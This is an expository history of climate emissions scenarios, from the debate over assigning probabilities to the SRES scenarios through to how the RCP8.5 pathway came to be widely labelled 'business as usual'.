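The MIT low and high scenarios gave 0.9 and 4.0°C of warming between 1990 and 2100, compared with 1.3 to 3.6°C for the six SRES scenarios in the same model. Webster and colleagues warned that their wider range was not a 95 per cent interval for warming, because it left out uncertainty in the climate model. When the MIT group later added that uncertainty, it obtained a mean of 2.5°C and a 95 per cent interval of 0.9 to 5.3°C without climate policy. Repeating the whole analysis with a strict climate policy gave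 0.7 to 3.2°C.

The numbers depend on the quality of the experts' judgment. All five economists belonged to the MIT programme that ran the study, and two co-wrote it, so averaging their opinions can't have captured the full range of views in the profession. They gave a 2.5 per cent chance that China's initial growth would exceed 8.5 per cent a year, but its economy then grew by about 10 per cent a year for a decade. This illustrates Grübler and Nakićenović's fear that probability distributions from experts would make the future look better understood than it was, though one miss does not discredit the method.

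### How the arguments held up

Schneider had predicted that others would supply the missing probabilities, and within weeks Wigley and Raper did. They were specialists whose climate model the IPCC had used, and they weighted the scenarios equally because SRES had offered no alternative. Omitting the probabilities had left the choice of weights to people who knew the climate better than they knew the world economy.

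He was less successful in showing that the SRES team could have done better. The two sets of calculations agree fairly well about the top of the range. The upper end of the later MIT interval, 5.3°C, lies between Wigley and Raper's 95th percentile (4.9°C) and their 99th (5.6°C). In the middle of the range the calculations differ by about half a degree, partly because they used different climate models and partly because of sulphur. So in 2002 a careful reader could have concluded that, barring surprises, warming of nearly 6°C by 2100 was improbable even without climate policy, but the odds of passing 3.5°C were still disputed. SRES had not given readers this much information, though it is still less than Schneider's formula requires.

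Grübler and Nakićenović were right that a scenario is not a random draw from the possible futures, and the arithmetic of grouping is a stronger argument for this than their own point about repeated experiments. Kandlikar and colleagues add that assigning a single probability to each outcome under deep uncertainty implies more precision than anyone has and assumes that the list of outcomes is complete. If the probabilities of the 40 SRES scenarios have to add up to 100 per cent, no probability remains for economic collapse or for a world with climate policy, both of which the SRES team deliberately excluded.

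None of this shows that informed opinion about emissions is worthless. Dessai and Hulme reviewed the debate in 2004 and thought "the jury is still out" on whether probabilities help people adapt to climate change. They thought the answer depends on the purpose, the timescale and the analyst's training.

Wigley and Raper later co-wrote a more cautious paper, the 2008 review by Knutti and colleagues. The review mentions the pair's earlier equal weighting of the scenarios as an assumption that analysts had "sometimes" made, and calls likelihoods across scenarios problematic. It argues that uncertainty about emissions comes from human decisions and is in that sense a choice. It therefore gives the probabilities of different amounts of warming separately for each emissions scenario, and assigns none to the scenarios themselves.

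## Attempts at a middle way, 2003 to 2008

Around 2002 some contributors to the IPCC began urging it to describe uncertainty in its next assessment with probability distributions that the scientific community could agree on. Nakićenović, who had led the SRES team and helped write the reply to Schneider, still thought this was a mistake. By 2004 he and three co-authors had proposed a way to compare policies without first agreeing on how likely each future was. Other researchers looked for a part of the problem where probabilities would be easier to defend, and a U.S. government review examined which readers needed them.

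### Starting from the policy

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) call the usual procedure "predict-then-act". An analyst estimates how likely each future is, calculates how well each policy would do on average, and recommends the one with the best result. They accept that this often works very well. For example, a bus company that knows how often brakes fail can use this procedure to decide when to replace them.

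They thought climate change was different for two reasons. It involves many decisions, which different people make for different places and periods, so there is no single total to maximise. Those people also face deep uncertainty, which arises when they disagree about any one of the model, the probabilities or the values. Two members of a town council could agree on the chance of a flood and still not agree on a plan, because one cares mainly about houses and the other about a wetland downstream.

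Lempert and colleagues also doubted that official probabilities would do much to settle disagreements, because decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose numbers fit their values and priorities. Schneider had complained that interested parties quote whichever end of a range suits them, and they could choose between rival probability distributions in the same way. A government that trusted one distribution might prepare too narrowly and be left exposed to outcomes outside it.

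The alternative, which they call "assess-risk-of-policy", starts with the available policies. The analyst takes one, searches for futures in which it would turn out badly, and looks for changes that would make it fail in fewer futures. A policy is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. The analyst uses probabilities only at the end, to work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

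Lempert and Schlesinger had used this method in 2002 to compare strategies for cutting emissions. They found that the best near-term choice depended on the chance of very large climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties they examined. A minister with those results would still have to make the difficult judgment of how likely each of the two was, but she would not need to know the probability of an A2 world.

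### Two uses for the same model runs

Both approaches can start from the same random sample of model runs. The town in the earlier example can spend $2 million on larger storm drains, or keep the old ones and suffer $20 million of damage if the world warms by more than 4°C. Suppose its engineer runs a model 1,000 times with randomly drawn values for emissions, climate sensitivity and other inputs, and warming exceeds 4°C in 120 of them.

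If she predicts first and then acts, she reports a 12 per cent chance of flooding. The expected damage is 2.4 million dollars, so the town should build the larger drains. But a colleague who thinks high emissions are less likely might draw the inputs differently and get 6 per cent. The expected damage would then be 1.2 million dollars, and the recommendation would reverse.

If she starts from the policy instead, she sorts the runs into the 120 in which the old drains fail and the 880 in which they hold, and looks for what the failures have in common. Perhaps nearly all of them combine a climate sensitivity above 3.5°C with growing coal use after 2040. Her colleague disagrees about the odds but can accept this description, because the weights don't affect which combinations of inputs flood the town. The council might then spend $200,000 to reserve the land beside the drains, and widen the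 drains if coal use is still growing in 2040.

Lempert and colleagues explain the difference by separating two uses of probability. One is to make a factual claim, for example that climate sensitivity is more likely to be 2.5°C than 4.5°C. The other is to summarise calculations, for example by showing that one policy beats another under any distribution that puts more weight above 3.5°C than below it. People easily mistake such a summary for a factual claim. A reader who saw only Wigley and Raper's percentages, for instance, could have taken them for a finding about the world and overlooked the equal weights used to calculate them.

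Lempert and colleagues wrote that their method is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because it forces people to decide which futures they will remain exposed to. Analysts also have to choose the models, the range of each input and the list of policies, and their sense of what is politically possible may influence that list. Lempert and colleagues advise reviewers to ask which plausible models, values and strategies the analysts left out. They think the method at least gives analysts a better incentive, because it rewards them for finding ways a policy could fail, whereas the usual approach tends to reward them for making uncertainty look small.

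That incentive is a real advantage, but a search can find only the failures that the sample contains. For example, an analyst who sampled only from the SRES scenarios would not learn how a failure of clean-air policy would affect a plan. The method also still requires some judgement of likelihood. An asteroid would defeat any drainage plan, but the engineer leaves it out because she thinks it too improbable to matter. The method therefore reduces the number of probabilities that people have to agree on, and for many decisions a rough threshold is enough. Lempert and colleagues preferred the usual approach where science can set firm limits to a problem, or where there is little scope for hedging.

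### Probabilities within a storyline

A second compromise kept the four SRES storylines without probabilities but assigned probabilities to outcomes within each. Brian O'Neill had already done this for population. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues extended the idea to the whole energy system in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008). They reasoned that it is hard to give a meaningful probability to a rate of economic growth without knowing whether the world will globalise or break up into regions. Assuming that globalisation continues makes the plausible range narrower and easier to estimate.

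The researchers used TIMER, a Dutch model that simulates yearly investment in energy for 17 world regions. They chose 26 uncertain inputs, including population, income, oil resources and the pace at which renewable energy improves. For each input, they looked for a range in the literature and narrowed it to fit the storyline. Where nothing more specific was available, they gave each storyline the upper, lower or middle half of the full range, depending on the narrative. If the literature put a growth rate between 1 and 3 per cent, for example, a "high" storyline would get 2 to 3 per cent and a "medium" one 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. They ran the model 750 times for each storyline, 3,000 times in all.

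| Storyline | Economic growth, 2000 to 2100 (% a year) | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (global, market-led) | 2.4 to 3.2 | 5.6 to 8.2 |
| A2 (regional, unequal) | 1.0 to 1.5 | 9.2 to 16.0 |
| B1 (global, clean) | 2.0 to 2.7 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| B2 (regional, environmentally minded) | 1.6 to 2.4 | 7.5 to 10.8 |

Total carbon dioxide emissions from energy over the century were between 800 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon in the B1 storyline, and between 1,200 and 2,500 billion in the other three. Annual emissions in 2100 ranged from 4 to 40 billion tonnes. Even within one clearly defined storyline, the uncertainty could exceed 40 per cent.

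The century's total emissions in A1, A2 and B2 overlapped heavily, and the most common totals in all three were between 1,500 and 2,000 billion tonnes. People who disagree about which of these worlds is most likely may therefore still expect similar emissions. B1 differed because its storyline includes a deliberate preference for clean fuels. Someone trying to guess the century's emissions most needs to judge whether the world will make that choice.

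The results don't give an overall chance of high emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues estimated the chance within each storyline but left readers to judge how likely each storyline was. To get the overall chance, a reader has to multiply the two numbers for each storyline and add up the products. Suppose emissions have a 30 per cent chance of passing some level in a fragmented world and no chance in a cooperative one. A reader who gives the fragmented world a 50 per cent chance gets an overall chance of 15 per cent, and one who gives it 10 per cent gets 3 per cent.

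Their method showed which uncertainties mattered in each world. Population was relatively important in A2, improvements in energy efficiency in A1, and preferences between fuels in A1 and B1. A single set of probabilities for all futures would have hidden these differences. But the rule of halving each range was a convention. The researchers admitted that such choices are partly arbitrary, and that only some of the ranges came from a formal survey of experts. Like the MIT group before them, they assumed that high growth in one region always meant high growth in the others. Two years earlier, Mort Webster, of the MIT group, and a colleague had found that replacing this assumption with the correlation seen in historical data considerably narrowed the range of emissions.

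Random sampling also missed some possibilities that the SRES storylines had covered. The Dutch researchers had expected that varying the technology inputs within A1 would reproduce its fossil-fuel and non-fossil versions, but the resulting range was narrower than the one in SRES. Deliberately describing a world that runs on coal produces a more extreme case than drawing 26 inputs at random, because the draws seldom all push emissions in the same direction. The SRES version may be too extreme to be likely, but it shows what such a world would emit.

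Van Vuuren and colleagues compared their results with other studies and found that most clustered around 1,400 billion tonnes for the century. They asked whether the cluster reflected the balance of evidence or a bias shared by modellers, but did not claim to know. They were more definite about their own storylines. They thought these were unlikely to come true because they excluded climate policy and surprises and assumed that the world would follow one path for a hundred years.

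### What readers do with a set of scenarios

In 2007 the U.S. Climate Change Science Program reviewed how people had used scenarios. Authors commonly published a high, a low and a middle case. Users tended to ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a confident projection, which removed the uncertainty the authors had meant to convey. SRES had an even number of storylines, but most analyses still used only two or three of its 40 scenarios.

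Governments often asked for a single projection. An official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told Schenk and Lensink that policymakers from every member country except the Netherlands wanted one reference scenario, not several, for its next environmental outlook.

An extreme scenario causes the opposite problem. Planners in a coastal city may need to consider the loss of a major ice sheet, however improbable, because the difference between half a metre and five metres of sea-level rise matters so much to the city. But people can overestimate the scenario's probability because it is vivid, and some will assume that the authors included it because they thought it likely. The Program therefore wanted authors to explain the different status of such a scenario "loudly and consistently".

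Its review describes a case from the U.S. Department of Defense. In 2002 a small planning office there asked a consulting firm, Global Business Network, to imagine how abrupt climate change could affect national security. The consultants described a shutdown of Atlantic currents around 2010, sharp cooling in Europe and 400 million migrants by 2020. They acknowledged that this scenario pushed the limits of plausibility. After the study came out in February 2004, a British newspaper claimed to have obtained it secretly and used it to criticise American climate policy, and other papers suggested that the government had suppressed it. The department had to explain that the study was a consultant's speculation and not policy.

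Scenarios without probabilities had worked better in the negotiations over the ozone layer. For years researchers had calculated ozone loss by assuming that emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases mainly responsible, would stay constant forever. They did this only to make models easier to compare, but people often mistook the results for realistic projections. In 1984 a scientific assessment compared several models under a few simple emissions trends. Constant CFC emissions led to very small losses of ozone under a wide range of assumptions about other gases, while growth above about 1 per cent a year led to large ones. According to the Program, this helped to persuade long-standing opponents of controls to accept limits on growth, and governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC production. The ozone negotiators did not need the probability of each trend because they could see which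 one to prevent, but climate negotiators have had no such clear dividing line.

### Which extremes to keep

The Program also concluded that whether a set of scenarios should include very high emissions depends on what the reader has to decide. The manager of a port or a water supply can do almost nothing about the world's emissions, so her scenarios should treat other people's climate policies like any other uncertainty and include their likely range. Rapidly rising emissions would probably cause visible warming and alarming forecasts, which would increase the pressure for cuts. If she thinks this pressure will be effective, she can reasonably leave the highest pathways out of her plans. The Program warned that the pressure might not be effective, because governments may lack the support or the capacity to act, and early investments can commit a country to fossil fuels for decades.

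A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs the highest pathways, because it has to know what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose the imaginary world from the start of this account will emit 13.4 billion tonnes of carbon in thirty years without a carbon tax and 8 billion with one. An adviser regards the tax as certain and shows parliament only the lower figure. Parliament decides that the problem is small and repeals the tax, which puts emissions back on course for 13.4 billion. The Program calls such reasoning contradictory, because a scenario that assumes a policy cannot show that the policy is unnecessary.

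The highest pathway in a set can therefore be essential for one reader and misleading for another, which became important when researchers used RCP8.5 for both purposes. National governments are both kinds of reader, since they negotiate over global emissions but must also prepare their own coasts and farms for whatever other countries emit. The Program suggested they might need two sets of scenarios. It also found no easy way to account for the decisions of future governments. Leaving most of the work to them seemed irresponsible, but assuming they would do nothing could lead today's governments to spend far too much.

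### The Program's verdict on probabilities

The Program considered the objections to probabilities raised in the dispute between Schneider and the SRES authors. It accepted that a rich storyline has no clear boundaries, which makes it hard to say exactly what has a 20 per cent chance, but suggested that authors could still use words such as "more likely" and "less likely". It was less persuaded by the worry that probabilities would influence the decisions they were meant to predict. For global emissions, scenarios would have to influence their readers very strongly, and those readers would have to influence emissions very strongly. Scenarios without stated probabilities also rest on some judgement of plausibility, so they should raise the same concern.

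Some opponents argued that users, not authors, should judge the odds. The Program thought this reasonable when a few expert users work closely with the authors and can challenge them. But when thousands of strangers use a report, its authors often know more than anyone else about how likely its contents are, and if they don't share that judgment, they withhold information that readers may need.

The Program found the case for probabilities strongest when the main output is a projection of one number or a few, and weakest when scenarios are complex and rely on narrative. SRES began with complex, narrative scenarios, but the team put most of its later effort into emissions figures and left the storylines underdeveloped. Most users took only the emissions figures, sometimes with those for population and economic output. The Program concluded that authors whose main product is a set of numbers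 may have a responsibility to say more about how likely those numbers are.

This sensible division of the question favours Schneider more than the review's even tone suggests. He had asked about the likelihood of a range of temperatures, and few people who quoted that range were interested in the storylines behind it. The Program conceded to the other side that explicit probabilities are less valuable in scenarios written in close consultation with the national officials who decide on emissions cuts, partly because those officials would be reading estimates of their own behaviour.

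### Castles and Henderson's attack on the growth assumptions

The probability debate concerned how to describe the scenarios, but Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, thought some of them should not have been included. In *The IPCC Emission Scenarios* (2003), they called the set "technically unsound" and argued that the IPCC should not base its next assessment on it.

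They objected mainly to the way SRES compared incomes. One can convert Indian incomes into dollars at the market exchange rate or at purchasing power parity, a rate that reflects what the money buys in India. Many things cost less in poor countries, so market rates make those countries look poorer than they are. In 1990 average income in the rich countries was 38 times that of developing Asia at market rates, but only about 9 times at purchasing power parity. If a scenario assumes that poor countries largely catch up by 2100, it has to assume much faster growth when it starts from the larger gap. Incomes in developing Asia would have to grow about 3.4 per cent a year faster than those in rich countries to close the larger gap completely in 110 years, and about 2 per cent a year faster to close the smaller one.

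Castles and Henderson concluded that even the SRES scenarios with the lowest emissions had improbably high growth in developing regions. They thought more realistic growth would have produced still lower emissions, and that the scenarios therefore did not cover the full range of uncertainty.

The IPCC invited Castles and Henderson to a meeting in Amsterdam in January 2003, but it settled little. Fifteen authors connected with SRES, including Nakicenovic and Grübler, then replied in *IPCC SRES Revisited* that one of the six models had also calculated growth at purchasing power parity for all four storylines. In A1, income per person in Asia grows 144-fold between 1990 and 2100 at market exchange rates, but 38-fold at purchasing power parity. The second figure equals growth of 3.3 per cent a year, which they considered in line with historical experience. Castles and Henderson restated their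 case later that year in *Economics, Emissions Scenarios and the Work of the IPCC*.

In a final response in 2004, the IPCC scenario authors argued that emissions do not depend on the unit economists use to measure income. A power station burns the same amount of coal whichever unit they use. If the new unit makes output look larger, it makes energy use per dollar look correspondingly smaller, as long as the modeller uses it consistently.

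They also tested the claim that slower growth would mean lower emissions. Starting from B2, they halved developing countries' income in 2100, from 18,000 to 9,000 dollars per person. World output fell from 232 to 145 trillion dollars, but annual emissions rose from 13.8 to 15.5 billion tonnes of carbon. In their model, poorer countries replace old equipment more slowly and adopt clean technology later, and this outweighed the effect of a smaller economy. The result shows that slower growth need not reduce emissions, but not that it usually increases them, because it comes from a single run by the team under criticism and depends on how strongly their model ties technical progress to growth.

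By then both sides accepted that poor countries could plausibly grow faster than rich ones, but they disagreed about how fast. The SRES team argued that leaving out rapid growth would have been a serious flaw in a study of uncertainty. They were right, because a range that excluded every future its critics found improbable would have been too narrow. In a footnote, they also agreed that B1 was "very optimistic" about incomes in poor countries.

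Schenk and Lensink proposed labels of this kind instead of numerical probabilities, which they feared would draw all the attention to the middle of the range. They thought such a label in the original report would probably have prevented the attack on B1's plausibility. Without any indication of likelihood, a critic who found a scenario improbable could only argue that it should not have been included. Other readers made the opposite mistake of treating an extreme scenario as the expected one. Schenk and Lensink cite a popular 2004 book that used A1FI, the fossil-fuel scenario with the highest warming, as "business as usual".

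### The Fourth Assessment Report

The IPCC had meanwhile decided to keep the scenarios. Its member governments agreed in November 2003 not to commission new baselines for the Fourth Assessment Report. The IPCC (2005) explained that researchers need years to adopt new scenarios and publish results from them. When the assessment appeared in 2007, much of its climate modelling relied on scenarios that were seven years old.

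Its Working Group III, on ways to cut emissions, compared the SRES scenarios with a literature that had grown to more than 750 scenarios. It reported that the range of emissions without climate policy had hardly changed since SRES. Population forecasts had come down, and economic projections to 2030 for some developing regions were now below the highest in SRES, so Castles and Henderson were partly right about growth. On exchange rates, the IPCC sided with the SRES team, finding that the choice made little difference to emissions if modellers applied it consistently. Agreement between scenarios is weak evidence that they are right, however, since many studies use well-known older scenarios as inputs or adjust new models to reproduce them.

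The meaning of "baseline" had also begun to change. The Kyoto Protocol had come into force in 2005, and the IPCC noted that even baseline scenarios now included some explicit policies to reduce emissions. A baseline in a new study might therefore not be comparable with one from SRES, which had excluded all such policies.

The IPCC took no side on probabilities in the assessment. Working Group III distinguished between scenarios that explore possible futures, studies that look for the most likely future, and probabilistic studies. The IPCC described the likelihoods in the probabilistic studies as having "a substantial subjective component". Working Group II, on the impacts of climate change, summarised the dispute in a single paragraph. Every method of giving probabilities to emissions requires someone to weight the possible outcomes, and the IPCC called this "a matter of considerable debate".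 It cited Schneider and the MIT group for the view that experts should do the weighting, since decision-makers would otherwise do it themselves with less skill. It cited Grübler and Nakićenović, and Lempert and colleagues, for the view that such probabilities may misrepresent deep uncertainty.

The same passage shows that researchers on impacts had not waited for an answer. Some sorted their results by the amount of warming, so readers could see the damage at 2 or 3°C without knowing which emissions had caused it. Others worked through every step from emissions to local effects. One such study estimated the chance of very low water in the River Thames and found that differences between climate models contributed more uncertainty than any other source, including the choice of emissions scenario.

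## How the highest pathway came to be called business as usual, 2009 to 2016

In April 2006, the IPCC decided to stop coordinating new emissions scenarios and leave them to researchers, who then produced four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). These trace greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate up to 2100. The researchers who developed RCP8.5, the highest pathway, intended it as a high case among many possible futures without climate policy. Within a few years, scientists and journalists were widely calling it "business as usual". The highest SRES scenario had already come to be described that way, partly because of Schneider.

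### Schneider's worst case

In *The worst-case scenario*, a *Nature* essay of 30 April 2009, Schneider imagined an atmosphere with 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2100. (This measure counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect.) The nearest SRES scenario was A1FI, the fossil-fuel one, which reaches about 950 parts per million of carbon dioxide. "I describe this scenario as business as usual," he wrote. He also called it the worst case, and he thought the likelihood of such extremes was uncertain and "probably low".

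Schneider had some evidence for the first description. From 2000 until the economic downturn of late 2008, actual emissions had exceeded those in the A1FI scenario. He warned that nobody can reliably extrapolate from a few years, but thought that if the pattern resumed, 1,000 parts per million would become more probable than the low-emission B1 scenario.

Schneider still gave subjective probabilities freely. He put the chance that Greenland's ice was already melting irrevocably at a few per cent, rising to about 25 per cent with another 1°C of warming and 90 per cent with another 3°C. He gave no probability for A1FI, so his estimate of extreme warming applied only if that scenario came about. The IPCC had estimated that warming by 2100 under A1FI was "likely" to be between about 2.5 and 6.4°C. Schneider took "likely" to mean a chance of 66 to 90 per cent and split the remainder evenly between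 warming above and below that range, which gave a 5 to 17 per cent chance of more than 6.4°C.

That figure holds only if the world follows A1FI, but he dropped this condition when he compared the risk with the odds at which people buy insurance. If A1FI had a one in ten chance, and no other scenario could produce so much warming, the overall chance would be between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. Insurance might be worth buying at those odds too, but a reader would need to know which odds applied. The calculation lacked a probability for A1FI, the kind of estimate Schneider had asked the SRES team for in 2001.

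### Four pathways chosen by their forcing

SRES had worked in sequence, so impact researchers could begin only after others had finished the storylines, the emissions and the climate runs. The Fifth Assessment Report was due in 2013, and climate modellers needed their inputs by about 2010. In September 2007, more than 130 people met at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands to plan a faster method, according to the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts, and Response*. They came from governments, aid lenders and three research communities: climate modellers, researchers on impacts and adaptation, and builders of integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use to calculate emissions.

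Climate modellers and integrated assessment modellers agreed to work in parallel. The climate modellers would start at once on a few scenarios from the published literature, while the integrated assessment modellers wrote new social and economic storylines. This was possible because a climate model needs only data on gases, particles and land use. The same emissions give the same results whether a large poor population or a small rich one burned the coal.

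The organisers therefore selected the pathways by radiative forcing. The IPCC counted 324 scenarios in the recent literature, 147 without climate policy and 177 that stabilised greenhouse gases, but fewer than forty covered all the main components of forcing. From these it defined four types. It expressed a forcing of F watts per square metre as a carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million using the formula 278 × e^(F/5.325), where 278 is the pre-industrial level. Each 3.7 watts added doubles the concentration, and 8.5 watts corresponds to about 1,370 parts per million.

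| Pathway | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Carbon dioxide equivalent (parts per million) | Home of the modelling team | Priority for climate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | Above 8.5 in 2100 and still rising | Above 1,370 | Austria | First |
| RCP6 | Levels off at 6 after 2100 | 850 | Japan | Last |
| RCP4.5 | Levels off at 4.5 after 2100 | 650 | United States | Second |
| RCP2.6 | Peaks near 3, then falls | 490 at the peak | Netherlands | First |

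Like the SRES team, the organisers wanted an even number of pathways, so that there would be no middle one. They also wanted the pathways far apart, because similar pathways produce climate model results that are hard to distinguish. Large models take a lot of computing time, so the climate modellers agreed on which pathways to run first if a group could not run all four. Every group would run the highest and the lowest, then RCP4.5 if it could, and RCP6 last.

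Three teams had published scenarios high enough to serve as the highest pathway. The IPCC's steering committee chose the one from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where Nakićenović worked, because it updated the A2 scenario from SRES and so allowed comparison with earlier assessments. It also had two features that impact researchers had requested, a large change in climate and a population made vulnerable by its size and slow economic development. These were sensible reasons for choosing a test case, but none concerned how likely the scenario was. The IPCC warned that no pathway was a forecast or a "best guess".

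### The world of RCP8.5

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a divided world in which poor countries hardly catch up with rich ones. Population reaches 12 billion by 2100, three billion fewer than in the original A2 scenario. World output reaches about 250 trillion dollars at 2005 prices, or some 20,000 dollars per person, which was well below the median in the literature. Countries prefer their own resources to imports and trade little in energy or technology.

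The high emissions in RCP8.5 come mainly from slow technical progress combined with a large population. Energy demand almost triples by 2100. Energy use per dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, whereas it fell by about 1 per cent a year from 1940 to 2000. Over a century, the slower rate cuts energy use per dollar by 39 per cent and the historical rate by 63 per cent, so the historical rate would leave energy demand in 2100 about 40 per cent lower with the same output.

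In RCP8.5, fossil fuels supply most of the energy. Renewables get cheaper by less than 10 per cent each time their capacity doubles, so even a thousandfold expansion would leave them at more than a third of their original cost. As easily accessible oil and gas run short, the world turns to tar sands, oil shale and above all coal. Coal use grows almost tenfold by 2100, partly to make liquid fuel. Annual greenhouse gas emissions triple to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide emissions over the century total 7,300 billion tonnes, or about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. The SRES scenarios had ranged from 770 billion to 2,540 billion tonnes of carbon, so RCP8.5 was high but within their range.

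Riahi and colleagues excluded climate policy from RCP8.5 but assumed that governments would carry out all existing and planned air quality laws and tighten them as people grew richer. Sulphur dioxide emissions in the scenario fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, and later to very low levels. RCP8.5 therefore combines the carbon dioxide emissions of a world that runs on coal with little of the sulphur that would have masked some of the warming.

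The IPCC placed RCP8.5 at about the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios, so roughly nine in ten had lower carbon dioxide emissions. It also warned against reading these percentiles as probabilities. Modellers had built many of the scenarios for comparison exercises with prescribed assumptions, or to match earlier studies, so the percentiles partly reflect what they had agreed to run. Readers could still see from the ranking that RCP8.5 was high for a scenario without climate policy.

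Detlef van Vuuren, who led the description of the RCPs as a set, later gave a better argument for thinking RCP8.5 less likely than a middling future. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather interviewed him for *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019), an article on the website Carbon Brief. Van Vuuren pointed out that emissions reach the RCP8.5 level only if several factors coincide, such as high population growth and heavy use of coal. Many more combinations of factors lead to a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre. Wigley and Raper had reasoned in the same way about temperature.

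### The only baseline in the set

All 40 SRES scenarios were baselines, so a reader could see how much emissions might vary without any climate policy. The RCPs combined futures with and without policy in one set of four. RCP2.6 and RCP4.5 included policies to cut emissions. The model run behind RCP6 did too, although many no-policy scenarios reached a similar forcing. Only RCP8.5 came from a run without climate policy. This left researchers with a single baseline, as in 1990, but this one came from near the top of the range.

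RCP8.5 was therefore the obvious baseline for anyone measuring what climate policy could achieve. Suppose that floods would cost a coastal city 10 billion dollars a year under RCP8.5, 6 billion in a middling future without climate policy, and 4 billion under RCP4.5. Compared with the middling future, policy saves 2 billion a year. An analyst who starts from RCP8.5 might put the saving at 6 billion, because they would count the 4 billion difference between the high baseline and the middling one as an effect of policy.

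The comparison is also flawed because the two pathways came from different models, each with its own assumptions about population and income, so part of the difference between them has nothing to do with policy. Hausfather quotes a 2010 warning from Richard Moss and his colleagues that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways. Moss had written the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty with Schneider.

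Riahi and colleagues made the comparison properly by keeping the population and storyline of RCP8.5 and having their model find the cheapest way to reach each lower level of forcing. Reaching 6 watts per square metre meant avoiding about 40 per cent of the century's carbon dioxide emissions, 4.5 watts about 60 per cent and 2.6 watts 87 per cent. For the lowest target, energy use per dollar had to fall twice as fast as in RCP8.5, and carbon per dollar about six times as fast. They noted that a different baseline, such as B1, would have led to different measures and costs.

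### How the wording changed

Riahi and colleagues themselves used the phrase "business as usual" twice to describe RCP8.5. Comparing their assumptions with the literature, they called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", apparently using "conservative" to mean cautious about progress. In their conclusions, they called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Modellers often use "business as usual" to mean a baseline, and there can be many baselines, so "high-emission" marked RCP8.5 as one of several possible scenarios. Without that adjective, "a" business-as-usual scenario easily becomes "the" business-as-usual scenario, which sounds like a forecast. Riahi told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

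Climate modellers had their own reason to prefer RCP8.5, which did not depend on the pathway being likely. A large change is easier to distinguish from the natural variability of the climate. Suppose that a region's average rainfall over twenty years varies by 10 per cent from one model run to the next by chance. Averaging four runs reduces this noise to 5 per cent, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 2.5 per cent. If modellers want a change to be at least twice as large as the noise, they need four runs to detect a change of 10 per cent and sixteen to detect one of 5 per cent. Halving the change therefore quadruples the computing needed to detect it.

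Researchers on impacts depended on other people's climate runs, and the agreed order for those runs gave priority to the highest and lowest pathways. A study that compares those two looks like a comparison between inaction and action. *Risky Business*, a project to estimate what climate change would cost the American economy, made this reading explicit. According to a commentary reproduced by Heins in *Climate Cooking*, the project described RCP8.5 as "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory" and treated policy as a way of moving from one RCP to another. The commentary is hostile to the project, but the quoted phrase shows how the meaning had shifted. Riahi and colleagues had compared RCP8.5 with other baselines, whereas *Risky Business* apparently asked which of the four RCPs came closest to a future without action. RCP8.5 was a defensible answer to that question, although the literature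 as a whole contained many lower baselines.

The label was also familiar to people who ran the assessments. Chris Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts for the Fifth Assessment Report, later defended it with Marcia McNutt, then president of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences. Heins's *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science* quotes them as writing that RCP8.5 "has long been described as a 'business-as-usual' pathway". They explained the term as continued reliance on fossil fuels with no climate policies, which is the definition of a baseline. They were right in that sense, but a newspaper reader would hardly have understood the phrase that way.

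Hausfather reported that "hundreds" of papers published after the Fifth Assessment Report called RCP8.5 business as usual, and that the media did too. He does not explain how he counted them. The number shows that the usage was common, but he gives no total for papers that used the pathway, so the share that mislabelled it can't be calculated. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a research centre at the University of Victoria in Canada, reported in 2021 that the description was widespread in scientific and popular writing.

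### Why the name stuck

The developers of the RCPs followed SRES in assigning no likelihoods to their scenarios. Schneider had predicted in 2001 that readers would supply their own likelihoods if none were given, and the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that critics of RCP8.5 made the same point in 2020. The history of A1FI, the highest SRES scenario, supports this view. A popular book in 2004 and Schneider in 2009 both called A1FI business as usual, although SRES offered many other baselines. These are only two instances, but they suggest that the highest scenario in a set without likelihoods can acquire the label even without the features specific to the RCPs.

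RCP8.5 did, however, come with a rough indication of its place in the range of scenarios. Its developers called it a high-emission scenario, and the IPCC published its percentile. Schenk and Lensink had hoped that verbal labels of this kind would prevent misunderstandings, but this one was lost as the pathway passed between groups of researchers. A qualification in a technical paper evidently does little to inform people who only download the data.

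The separation between research communities explains how the qualification got lost. The evidence is strongest for this explanation because the organisers saw the danger in advance. In 2008 the IPCC observed that the three communities "lack a tradition of working together" in most respects. The leaders of the planning effort added that no institution existed to help them communicate, and that success was "by no means assured". The new storylines were meant to supply a range of baselines. They were due around 2010 but came out in 2017, with no-policy scenarios ranging from 5.0 to 8.5 watts per square metre. Until 2017, researchers had the climate runs without that range of baselines. Glen Peters, a Norwegian energy and emissions researcher, told Hausfather that by 2019 only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" understood why the two sets of pathways existed.

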